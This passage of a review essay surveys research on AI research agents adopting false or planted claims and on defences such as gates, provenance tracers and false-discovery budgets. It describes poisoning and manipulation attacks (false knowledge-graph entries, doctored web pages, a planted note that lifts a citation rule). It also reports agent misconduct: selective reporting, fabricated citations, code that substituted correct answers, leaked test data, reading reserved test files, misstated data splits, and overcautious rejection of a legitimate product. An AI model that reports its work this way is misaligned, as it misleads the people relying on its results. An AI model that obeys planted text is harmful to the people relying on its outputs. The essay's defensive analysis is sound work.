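- **Knowledge-verifiable** claims can't be settled from that material, but the model may know enough to reject them. Adoption depended on the model, and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had accepted.
- **Runtime-dependent** claims concern how software behaves when it runs, which neither the material nor the model's knowledge settles. All the tested models adopted them almost every time.

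The same pattern appeared with false claims about 11 real software vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 rejected the claims about the three vulnerabilities that were well documented before its training ended, but adopted all seven runtime-dependent claims about newer vulnerabilities. An earlier model had adopted the remaining claim, but Opus 4.6 had enough information about the software to reject it.

These rates are weaker support for the classification than they appear, because Park and colleagues assigned the classes for the real vulnerabilities partly by whether the agent had adopted the claim. The 100% adoption rate in the runtime-dependent class is therefore partly true by definition. A proper test would classify new claims first and run the agents afterwards.

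The underlying idea is still sensible, and it applies to other kinds of research. For example, the rest of the notebook may contain nothing about the claim that an additive raises yield by 12%, and a model is unlikely to know the answer for that particular reaction. A careful reader could only mark the claim as unverified, but a new experiment could settle it. None of the security agents tried the equivalent, such as checking the exact software version or running a test.

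An agent may accept a false claim even when it has the means to refute it. When Yang and colleagues altered a tool's results for calculations that the models got right without it, the models adopted the wrong result 33.5% of the time. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, most reports adopted false conclusions that web searches could have exposed. The three classes therefore indicate where judgement might work, but not how often it will.

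Park and colleagues also told agents to separate claims they could verify from claims they couldn't. In five runtime-dependent cases, adoption fell from 100% to about zero, because the agents set the claim aside and went back to the source code. The instruction worked even though the agents hadn't established whether the claim was true. It would help less if they had no reliable source to go back to, as may happen with a newly discovered vulnerability. Similarly, retrieving several documents helps only if at least some of them are correct.

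### A named threat and general scepticism

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested whether telling a reviewer to be suspicious protects against false entries in a knowledge graph, a database that records things and the links between them. Like the poisoned datasets, these entries are false data rather than false text. The graph described a large body of software, and the false entries recorded a safety check that one program did not have.

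Nine models queried the graph with a tool and then answered whether the program was protected. They accepted the false entries in all 269 completed trials. Replacing that question with an open-ended request to assess the program's security reduced acceptance to between 3% and 55% in the three models tested.

The researchers then asked three of the models to review their own answers, using two versions of the request. In the named version, they pointed to the false entry and asked whether an attacker could have planted it. In the general version, they asked the model to look critically at the quality and origin of its evidence.

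| Share of answers in which the reviewer raised the alarm | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named threat, false entry, data given as text | 100% | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Named threat, false entry, data from a tool | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| General scepticism, false entry | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| General scepticism, clean data | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |

The general reviewer's catch rates are less impressive when compared with its false alarms. Suppose a graph has 100 entries, of which 10 are false, and a reviewer flags 73.3% of the false entries and 73.3% of the true ones. It will flag about 7 false entries and 66 true ones, so 10% of the flagged entries will be false, the same share as in the whole graph. A flagged entry is therefore no more likely to be false than any other entry.

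A flag multiplies the odds that an entry is false by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate, so when the two rates are equal, the odds stay the same. With only 30 trials in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small real difference, but there is no sign of a useful one.

The named reviewer caught false entries more often when the data came from a tool. But Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues do not report how often it flagged genuine entries. A model might agree that almost any entry could be planted if someone points to it and suggests an attack. The method also requires the defender to know which entry to ask about, and finding that entry is most of the task.

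*DRNOISE* gives better evidence that specific guidance helps, because it scores correct answers, which an agent can't produce by doubting everything. With the false page present, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 out of 100. Instructions that distinguished high-level summaries from detailed records raised it to between 64 and 67. However, the people who wrote those instructions knew that the false pages were summaries, and an attacker could plant false records instead.

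A general warning to be sceptical can backfire. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced real brands with invented ones in web pages and asked 12 models for product recommendations. Telling the models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands raised the share of answers recommending a fake by 10.5 percentage points on average. Luo and Chen suggest that the warning drew the models' attention to a brand they would otherwise have ignored. Two filters removed 90% and 95% of the fakes, but also discarded roughly two thirds of the legitimate recommendations.

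Some models resist manipulated pages much better than others. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), such pages got the product they promoted recommended in 31.4% of cases with Gemini 3 Flash and never with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a smaller test on add-ons for AI agents, Claude rejected a legitimate product in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had manipulated anything. Its perfect score may therefore reflect general reluctance as well as good judgement.

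Apart from naming the threat, giving the models a second source helped most in the knowledge graph experiment. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues gave three models a tool for searching the actual source code, which showed that the safety check did not exist. Two of the models no longer accepted the false entry in any of their 10 trials, and the third accepted it in two of eight. They usually pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. Sterner instructions to verify everything had no measurable effect when the models had nothing to verify it against.

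The researchers' first recommendation is to give agents read-only connections to the graph, so that nobody can plant an entry through them. Because the permissions enforce this restriction regardless of the model's judgement, it would work equally well with a model that is easily misled. It would not stop someone from corrupting the data before it reached the graph.

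## How much the model decides: 25,000 runs of scientific agents

A designer who relies on model judgement can hope that the next model will judge better. That hope is justified to the extent that an agent's performance comes from its model rather than its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control loop around the model. The strongest evidence that the model matters more comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García et al., 2026), which ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. It attributes 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the model and only 1.5% to the scaffold. The tasks contained no planted false findings, so the study shows how well agents use evidence they gather themselves, which is only part of resisting a falsehood.

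### The tasks and the scaffolds

Some tasks followed a fairly standard procedure, such as simulating a molten material. Others required the agent to form hypotheses and test them. In one, it had to identify the ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents, measuring acidity and watching for precipitates. A simulator calculated each observation from thermodynamic data, and the agent had only a limited amount of the solution, so it could not run every test.

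The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds with the same tools and tasks. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and next action in a single stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model requests tools in a format that the software interface reads directly.

### Dividing the variance

Ríos-García and colleagues first gave the models separate questions about each domain, some on facts and some on inference. From the answers, they estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, using a method from educational testing that allows for some questions being harder than others. They then fitted an equation for *p*, the probability that an agent succeeds:

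log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = baseline + ability + setting + task + scaffold + minor terms

The ability term combines the knowledge and reasoning scores, each multiplied by a fitted weight. The setting is the domain and difficulty level. The published percentages are each term's share of the variation on the left-hand side, so the 41.4% figure does not mean that the model decides 41.4% of runs.

The paper's appendix gives a slightly higher figure for the model's share, 45.2% (90% interval 41.4% to 48.8%). The setting accounts for 32.5% and the individual task for 20.7%. The researchers also tried seven other versions of the equation, and the model's share remained much larger than the scaffold's. The model's share ranged from 31% to 46%, while the scaffold's stayed below 4% even when combined with two minor terms.

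The model's share may still be somewhat too high. Each ability score is for one model in one domain, and it will be lower in a domain where all three models found the questions hard. Some of the difference between domains may therefore count as a difference between models.

### What a small average can hide

The equation has a single scaffold term for all three models, so it cannot show whether a scaffold helps one model and hinders another. The published scores show that this happened. Ríos-García and colleagues report success rates for 17 combinations of domain and difficulty, and their simple averages are:

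| Average success rate | ReAct | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 32% |

Changing the scaffold made little difference to two of the models, but it moved GPT-OSS from last place to second. On one task, placing a molecule on a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS went from 0% to 100%. The likely reason is formatting rather than scientific ability. GPT-OSS produced malformed responses in 41% of its traces, compared with 0.5% for Claude, and a common error was leaving out the closing tags that ReAct requires.

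Differences between models account for about 77% of the variation among these six averages, the average effect of the scaffold for 5%, and the interaction between the two for 18%. The interaction arises because a scaffold suits some models better than others. The model still matters most, but the scaffold matters much more than one would infer from the 1.5% figure.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, measured the interaction directly by running five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in their scores on questions that all of them answered. This fits the pattern with GPT-OSS, where the better scaffold probably helped more by letting the model finish than by improving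 its reasoning.

### Similar models and different models

A factor's share of the variance also depends on which options the researchers compared. GPT-4o, from 2024, is much less capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, while both scaffolds were simple.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and models of similar capability, the scaffold often affects performance more than the model does. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to a different scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points. Much of their evidence comes from published cases like this one, which may overrepresent changes that made a big difference. They accept that the model will dominate when one model is far more capable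 than the others, so their argument is compatible with the results of Ríos-García and colleagues.

Other comparisons give very different percentages:

- In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), three models in three scaffolds attempted 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The model's share is nine times the scaffold's, but both are small.
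- *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 26.7 percentage points more of a set of retail tasks with tool calling than with ReAct. There were only 15 tasks, so the difference is four tasks.
- According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a coding benchmark depending on its scaffold, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%.

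The survey's figures suggest that better models depend less on their scaffold, at least for coding. But the survey covers fewer scaffolds for the later models, and high scores have less room to vary.

This evidence favours a much better model over a slightly better prompt. It is less useful for choosing between a better model and a gate.

### Why these results do not measure gates

Neither scaffold in the main study could block a claim, because each passed the model's requests to the tools and accepted whatever final answer the model gave. Ríos-García and colleagues say they left out more elaborate designs and their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve. Their conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning therefore goes further than the comparison supports.

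Even if the runs had included a gate, success rates might not have shown its benefit. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 40 right, and a gate then rejects 50 of the 60 wrong answers and none of the right ones. The share of reported answers that are wrong falls from 60% to 20%, but the success rate stays at 40% because rejected and wrong answers both count as failures. The success rate would rise only if a rejection led the agent to try again and succeed.

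Some newer scaffolds are designed to change how agents handle evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes one that keeps an explicit causal model of the agent's beliefs and checks each revision against the accumulated evidence. This scaffold outperformed baseline agents in three domains, which counts against the idea that only training can help.

The protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) ties every change of belief to a recorded piece of evidence. With planning alone, agents did not explicitly revise their beliefs. With the protocol they did, but they never overturned a hypothesis they had initially given a probability above 0.7. Those hypotheses may have been right, or the agents may have been reluctant to give up ideas they started out confident in. Recording belief changes makes this easier to investigate, but it doesn't force an agent to revise its beliefs.

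### What the reasoning traces contain

Ríos-García and colleagues also examined how agents reached their answers. They used only ReAct runs, because those contain written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in short overlapping sections and labelled the hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence and judgements. In a second pass, it drew links between them, for example from a piece of evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. A program then searched these graphs for fixed patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to any later judgement or hypothesis.

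By this measure, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after evidence against it in 26%. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that these figures come from 619 annotated runs, not from all 25,000, and that a run counted if the agent ignored evidence at least once. The rates differed considerably between models:

| Share of traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
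|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a belief after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revised any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude solved the most tasks but also ignored evidence in the largest share of its traces. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, which gave it more results to leave unused. The 68% figure is therefore a poor measure of how badly an agent reasons, because an agent that runs 20 tests and overlooks one irrelevant result counts the same as one that overlooks everything.

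The method may also overcount ignored evidence. The annotating model had instructions to omit a link if it was uncertain, and evidence is marked as ignored when a link is missing. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the annotations, but checking existing links is a weaker test of whether others are missing.

The revision figure has a different problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise. The paper's table also conflicts with a passage in its appendix. The figures in the table fit the overall revision rate of 26%, but the passage gives rates of 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, which don't fit it.

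Claude did about twice as well as GPT-4o at revising hypotheses. This supports the hope that newer models will respond better to contrary evidence, though even Claude revised a hypothesis in fewer than half of its traces. All three models are now at least a year old, so the study cannot show how today's models would do.

### Noticing a fault and carrying on

One trace shows why recognising a problem may not be enough. Claude was identifying a molecule from its spectra and guessed that it was an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real measurement showed three. Claude wrote that this ruled out the ester. Two messages later it submitted the ester as its final answer, arguing that simulations can contain errors.

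A program that compared the two hydrogen counts could have rejected this answer, though it might also have rejected some correct ones, because simulated spectra are imperfect.

Similarly, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM reviewers often raised concerns about a fabricated paper's integrity but still gave it a score high enough for acceptance. LLM judges of neuroimaging claims can also accept a result despite a visible confound (another factor that could explain it).

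Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents could recover from bad reasoning already in their history. They replayed part of an earlier run, repeated its tool calls, and let the agent continue as though the steps were its own. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. In two chemistry domains that required hypothesis testing, starting from a nearly complete failed run reduced success to 12% or less. In a more routine domain, where agents built a program to predict material properties, success stayed at 40% or above.

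This is the closest the study comes to a planted false finding, and it suggests that agents are bad at abandoning an error they take to be their own. But replaying a failed run also repeats its experiments. In the ion task, that uses up some of the limited sample, so the agent may have had less chance to recover even if it recognised the mistake.

Good reasoning didn't transfer easily either. Seeing one or two steps from a successful run helped agents with routine work, but in hypothesis testing they needed almost the whole run to benefit. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness lies in the model. That seems reasonable for the agent's ability to find an answer, but replaying steps doesn't test whether a program could stop a wrong answer.

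### Rejecting a false premise

Models can also use evidence well. In Eulig's particle-physics study, all five agents rejected a false statement in the background section of their instructions. That section also contained a claim about the spread of the light's arrival times that was true at some distances, so the agents had to do more than distrust the whole passage. Two Gemini models, run once each, also rejected the false statement.

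With no background and an open-ended question, Claude did much worse. None of five runs found a measure that reliably separated muons from electrons, and in three the agent made the same mistake. These agents calculated what share of the light arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's duration. At 10 metres the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that light from electrons has a sharper leading edge.

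The real cause was the amount of light. An electron event produced about eight times as many recorded photons as a muon event. A few late photons stretched its duration, so most of the others fell within the first quarter of that time. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the order reversed, and the window contained 17% of the light for electrons and 37% for muons. None of the three agents did this calculation, although they had the data for it.

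The same model therefore rejected a false claim when the task required the relevant calculation, but defended a similar one when it didn't. Such a requirement can also be too loose. All five agents that followed Eulig's mandatory procedure measured early light. Four of them used windows of at least five nanoseconds, which were too wide to show the difference clearly, and discarded the measure.

By Eulig's own labelling, 4 of 20 Claude runs and 3 of 8 Gemini runs produced a result that looked right but justified it with wrong physics. In one of these runs for each model, the agent had first rejected the planted falsehood.

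### Familiar laws in altered worlds

An agent may also start from a false premise of its own, such as a law that holds in the real world but not in the data it has been given. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) tested this with simulated worlds. In one, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. In another, drag increased with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. The agent, a version of Claude Code with scientific software, saw a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to report the law.

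Chauhan uses Bayes' rule to describe the conflict. The odds of the unfamiliar law after seeing the data are its prior odds multiplied by how much better it explains the data than the familiar law does. If an agent initially considers the familiar law 100 times more likely, the data must favour the unfamiliar law by a factor of more than 100 before the agent should prefer it. Nobody can read these prior odds from a language model, so the experiment instead varies whether the familiar law is true.

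A program used each reported law to predict later observations and a new situation, and a separate check compared the law's form with that of the law that had generated the data. In 20 trials with altered laws, eight answers predicted well and five had the right form, but only two passed both tests.

The results of the two tests differed most for drag and gravity. All five drag laws predicted well, but only one had the right form. In one of these trials, the agent's analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, but the agent chose linear drag because it was simpler. For gravity, four of five answers had roughly the right exponent, but only one predicted well. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the other numbers may have built up over several orbits. One agent reached the right exponent by noticing that the orbit slowly rotated, which it would not do under Newton's law.

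In the drag trials, a statistical gate that tested only predictions would have accepted all five laws, including the one that the agent had chosen against its own analysis. In the gravity trials, the same gate would have made the opposite error, rejecting three laws with the right form. Held-out data can expose a false law only where its predictions differ noticeably from those of the true law.

Chauhan does not claim that knowledge of the familiar laws caused the failures. Chauhan planned 60 trials, half of them controls with ordinary laws, but only 22 had been graded when the paper appeared, and two of those were controls. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the data in each world contained enough information to identify the altered law. An agent that reported the familiar law may have trusted its prior knowledge too much, or it may have had too little evidence to reject that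 law.

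## Requiring a recorded run behind every claim

Claude submitted the ester against the evidence of a simulation it had actually run. An agent can also report results from an experiment that crashed or that it never ran. A program can stop this kind of false claim fairly easily by looking up a record of the run. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that treats an agent's claims as unproven until a program finds a finished run behind them.

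The records are in MLflow, an open-source program for logging machine-learning experiments. MLflow gives each run an identifier and stores the run's status, measured values and output files under it.

### A gate before the run and a gate after it

Before any code runs, the agent has to write down what will count as success. For training an image model, this contract might name the run's identifier, a permitted range for the model's error, and three files the run must produce. It also requires the run to end with the status "finished".

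The approval gate checks whether these criteria are well formed. It rejects a contract that lacks a required field, names no files, gives a metric without a type or range, or has a placeholder such as "to be generated" where the identifier should be. Three language-model agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7, so code enforces only part of this gate. The agent can try to correct a rejected contract at most twice.

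The verification gate comes after the run. A program takes the identifier from the contract and queries the log:

1. Does a run with this identifier exist?
2. Is its status "finished"?
3. Are all the named files there?
4. If the contract requires particular metrics, are they in the log and within range?

A claim that fails any of these checks stays out of the report unless a retry fixes the problem. If files are missing, the agent tries to regenerate them, and if the run crashed, it repairs the code. But if a metric is out of range, the system sends the agent back to revise the contract, on the assumption that the criteria were too strict or wrongly specified. The agent can therefore move the threshold after seeing the result, so a result reported as meeting its criteria may not have met the original ones.

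### Eight tasks

Chen compared three versions of the system, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on eight small computing tasks. One version had no gates and relied on prompts that told the agents to reflect on and criticise their work.

| | Tasks attempted | Tasks verified | False claims, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Verification gate only | 8 | 5 or 6 | 25% |
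| Both gates | 8 | 7 | 0% |

The prompt-only agents claimed success on all eight tasks, and the log contained no adequate evidence for any of them. With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate blocked the eighth. The whole set took 26 minutes, compared with 24 for the prompt-only version. (Chen gives two different totals for the version with only the verification gate.)

These results are weak evidence, mainly because Chen scored the systems by nearly the same criterion that the verification gate enforces. Chen counted a claim as false if the system marked it as successful but the log lacked the evidence. Any claim that passes the gate has that evidence almost by definition, so the gated system was almost guaranteed to score zero. Logging was optional for the prompt-only agents, so one that did the work properly but saved it elsewhere would have scored no better than one that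 did nothing.

The score also doesn't measure whether the results were right. One task was to export a chart, and the stated check was that an image file with the right name existed, so a blank image would have passed.

The 25% figure doesn't fit Chen's own definition, under which the rate should have been zero here too. In Chen's descriptions of the two failed tasks, the verification gate detected the missing evidence and rejected both claims, so neither false claim got through. The approval gate helped by making the agent fix both contracts before it wasted a run. In one case, the agent had promised eight metrics, but its code produced only five. After the approval gate rejected the contract, the agent dropped the other three metrics and passed. This saved computing time, but an agent could drop an inconvenient measurement in the same way.

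The approval gate may also have blocked a good result. It stopped the chart task because of placeholder values in the contract, but the same task had passed in the version with only the verification gate.

Each system attempted each task only once, although an agent may log its files on one attempt and not on the next. Chen argues that one attempt is enough because a run identifier either exists or doesn't, but this makes only the lookup deterministic, not the agent's behaviour. A system with a substantial failure rate could also complete eight tasks without a failure. The tasks themselves are unclear, since different parts of the paper describe the same one as loading a set of photographs, training a model on handwritten digits, or recovering from a software import error. EviBound is a clear design for a gate, but the test provides little evidence of how much the gate helps.

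### What coded checks reject in practice

OmniScientist, the agent whose results must pass a program before it can finish, provides better evidence on what such gates stop. Li and colleagues counted every rejection in 36 runs on real datasets. Coded checks sent the agent back 115 times, and only four runs passed without a rejection. Besides the check on the experiment, there is one on the research idea, which requires at least five candidate ideas and three literature searches and rejects phrases such as "no prior work".

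Only one rejection was for a number missing from the code's real output. The most common fault was selective use of results, which accounted for 51 rejections in 26 of the runs. Typically the agent had run a broad set of analyses and tried to present a non-significant result as a finding. Another 49 rejections were for fields the agent had left blank, such as its verdict on the hypothesis.

To pass the check, the agent had to remove the non-significant analysis from the paper and leave it in the run's log. Removed analyses still count in the statistical correction, but 67 of the 332 analyses, about a fifth, appear only in the logs. The check stops the agent from presenting a weak result as a finding, but it may also keep readers from seeing a failed analysis that should make them doubt the main claim.

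Li and colleagues found only one untraceable number and conclude that outright fabrication is rare. That may be true, but their program only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the output. The agent ran code about 32 times per experiment on average, so a wrong number had many chances to match some number in that output.

### Tracing a number to the right result

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers that nine agents had written on 15 open research problems. The researchers had the agents' complete working files, so they could check where each number came from. They labelled 211 numerical results by hand and found 53 that the files did not properly support.

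In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the files but described something else. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum computation, but the 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an error, or the baseline model's score as the new method's. A program that searched the files for the value alone would have accepted 50 of the 53.

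Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tries to trace each number to the specific result it is supposed to describe. It works in three steps:

1. Find every saved value that rounds to the reported number.
2. Score how many words the sentence or table cell around the number shares with the labels on the saved value, such as its file name and column heading.
3. Repeat the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same context. For 0.8749, they include 0.8747 and 0.8751.

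The tracer certifies the number only if the number's score is high enough and is higher than the scores of all ten decoys. The tracer uses no language model, so the same files always produce the same verdict.

The researchers compared it with an LLM verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, which received the human labellers' instructions and the three best-matching entries from the files.

| | Traceable claims accepted, of 158 | Untraceable claims accepted, of 53 |
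|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 50 (94%) |
| LLM verifier | 95% | 19 (36%) |
| Tracer | 49% | 7 (13%) |

The sample deliberately included many claims that the tracer had certified, which inflates both percentages. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims in the papers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the tracer certifies only 23% of them. But the claims it does certify are usually traceable (78 of 85).

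A gate that refused everything the tracer could not certify would lose a large share of sound results. In both of the study's samples, more than half of the uncertified claims were traceable. Often the tracer had found the right entry, but the sentence contained so many numbers that its words matched the entry poorly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend sending uncertified claims to a person and using the LLM verifier to help sort them. Among claims not used to tune the methods, the tracer and the verifier both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable.

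A model's verdict can also depend on the judge's setup. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had two LLM judges, with different models and software, assess 30 of the papers against the same integrity criteria. One passed six and the other 12.

### Reviewing the text and running the code

Tracing a number to its output file does not help if the code that produced the file is faulty. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment in which this happened. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. They kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every one they tested.

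One laboratory's agents also founded a journal, with other agents as referees. Referees who saw only the text objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so they did hardly better than if they had objected at random.

Reading the code was far more informative. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor read the code of three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. In one, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then audited its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

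A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 minor ones. The referees' labels were therefore only a rough guide to which criticisms would overturn a conclusion. Times Higher Education reports that the researchers similarly concluded that running code and data exposed flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

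Much of this process still depended on judgement. Models wrote the criticisms, and the editor found the three faulty submissions by reading code. Running the scripts then showed which criticisms mattered, something the text-only referees had judged poorly. The agents in the knowledge-graph experiment improved in much the same way once they could search the source code.

### The same rule in a prompt and in code

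A designer could simply tell an agent to do all this. Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026), in *Paper Pilot*, tested this approach with a rule about citations. They gave a model four real papers and asked it to write about six subtopics, with at least one citation for each. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics. The rule, which was only in the prompt, was to cite only those four papers and mark any gap with a placeholder.

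Without the instruction, GPT-5.2 invented or misattributed 34 of 135 citations. With it, neither GPT-5.2 nor the older GPT-4o-mini fabricated any of the 168 citations they gave, and they marked 88 of 90 unsupported subtopics as gaps.

Jha and colleagues then tried to make the models break the rule in two ways. First, they planted a note among the supplied papers saying that the restriction no longer applied. Neither model broke the rule for any of 60 unsupported subtopics. Second, the user replied to the first draft that the editor would not accept placeholders and wanted a real citation for each. GPT-4o-mini then broke the rule in 26 of 36 cases and GPT-5.2 in two of 24.

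The researchers call these results preliminary, and both models come from one company. The newer model resisted much better, so this weakness may shrink as models improve. The pressure also came from the user, whom a model has more reason to obey than a document it has retrieved. Still, the script that scored the drafts compared every citation with the permitted list, so it could also have been used to reject any draft that cited a paper outside the list, regardless of any appeal to an editor. It could not have judged whether a permitted paper supported the sentence that cited it.

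The prompted rules worked less well when a violation was harder to define. When asked to polish an approved paragraph without changing its claims, the models strengthened the claims in 28 of 45 revisions, mostly by removing cautious wording.

A written rule can also fail when nobody is attacking it. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes using an autonomous research program built from language models to develop software that names songs during live shows by the band Goose. The plan required training data to be kept separate from test data, and the program reported a clean split. But its code had paired the recordings first and then split the pairs at random, so the same performance could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. The software could therefore score well by recognising performances from its training data. Its score fell once the split was corrected.

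Meiklejohn then wrote a stricter method, which reserved 25 recordings for a single final test. The program opened 22 of them while still choosing its approach. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from reading them. Meiklejohn also warned in the method against treating the first and last 90 seconds of every track as composed rather than improvised, but the code did so anyway.

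Some of these failures would be easy to prevent in code. A program can stop training from starting if any performance is in both sets, and file permissions can keep reserved recordings locked until someone formally releases them. Meiklejohn also wants a run to stop whenever its code contradicts the written method, which is harder because comparing code with prose takes judgement unless someone has turned each rule into a test. Meiklejohn's account covers only one project, and the proposed controls were not in place, so it is evidence of how written rules fail but not of how well coded ones would work.

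### A perfect record of a false finding

Suppose an agent subject to all these checks downloads the poisoning experiment's altered hiring data, in which the gap between majority and minority applicants appears to widen after 2021. The agent writes a proper contract, loads the file, runs a sensible analysis and finds the widening gap. It logs the run and copies the number correctly into its report.

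OmniScientist's program would pass the number, as it does any number computed from a doctored file, and EviBound's would find a finished run with the right files and metrics. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tracer could match the number to the right result, and rerunning the code would give the same answer. The conclusion would still be false, even though every check was correct. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that their tracer certifies where a number came from, but not whether the experiment behind it was sound.

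This can happen without an attacker. Some of the 936 agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the result as a collapse in a model's ability to improve itself. The plotted points came from real runs. Agents also misread genuine results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect.

Once somebody discovers that a dataset is false, a good record shows which claims depended on it. Meiklejohn had no such record. After deleting two abandoned projects, Meiklejohn found 1,120 of their files in shared storage, and a later project had already used 131 of them. Removing them barely changed the results in that case. But you can't tell from the record alone that a dataset is false. That takes other evidence, such as a new experiment or data that the attacker could not alter.

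## An error budget that the agent cannot skip

A program can confirm that an agent obtained p = 0.003, but that p-value is weak evidence if the agent also ran 300 other tests. OmniScientist's gate corrects for all the tests in one experiment. An agent that works for weeks needs a running correction, because nobody knows in advance how many hypotheses it will test. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Karen Sargsyan of Academia Sinica in Taiwan describes a program that keeps a budget for false discoveries and counts every test against it.

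### Why a fixed threshold fails

If a claim is false and the test is sound, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below 0.05 one time in 20. With 20 false claims, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100, it is over 99%.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. At a fixed threshold of 0.05, 41% of the discoveries were false, close to the 36% in Colquhoun's example, which had the same share of true hypotheses.

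Human analysts also run too many tests, but each test takes them time, which limits how many they can run. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), which describes an agent that helps companies compare versions of a product, points out that agents remove this limit. An agent can run another comparison with almost no effort, and each one adds another chance of a false positive.

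The agent's own restraint is not a reliable substitute for an error budget. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), coding agents sometimes avoid p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant, but their restraint gives no statistical guarantee. The paper proposes rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data, estimating how strongly it favours analyses that look significant, and correcting its p-value accordingly.

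The problem also occurs outside simulations. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models searched for patterns in the behaviour of other models. Without a correction, the search methods had false discovery rates between 40% and 95%.

### A budget that discoveries refill

The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among all the tests. For 2,000 tests, each threshold would be 0.000025, which few real effects would pass. Someone would also have to know the number of tests beforehand.

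*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proposed a method called LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), which decides on each claim as it arrives. LORD starts with a small budget, known as wealth. Each test uses up an amount equal to its threshold, and each discovery adds some back. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that testing can therefore continue indefinitely without the thresholds shrinking towards zero, as long as discoveries keep coming.

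Sargsyan uses this version of the rule:

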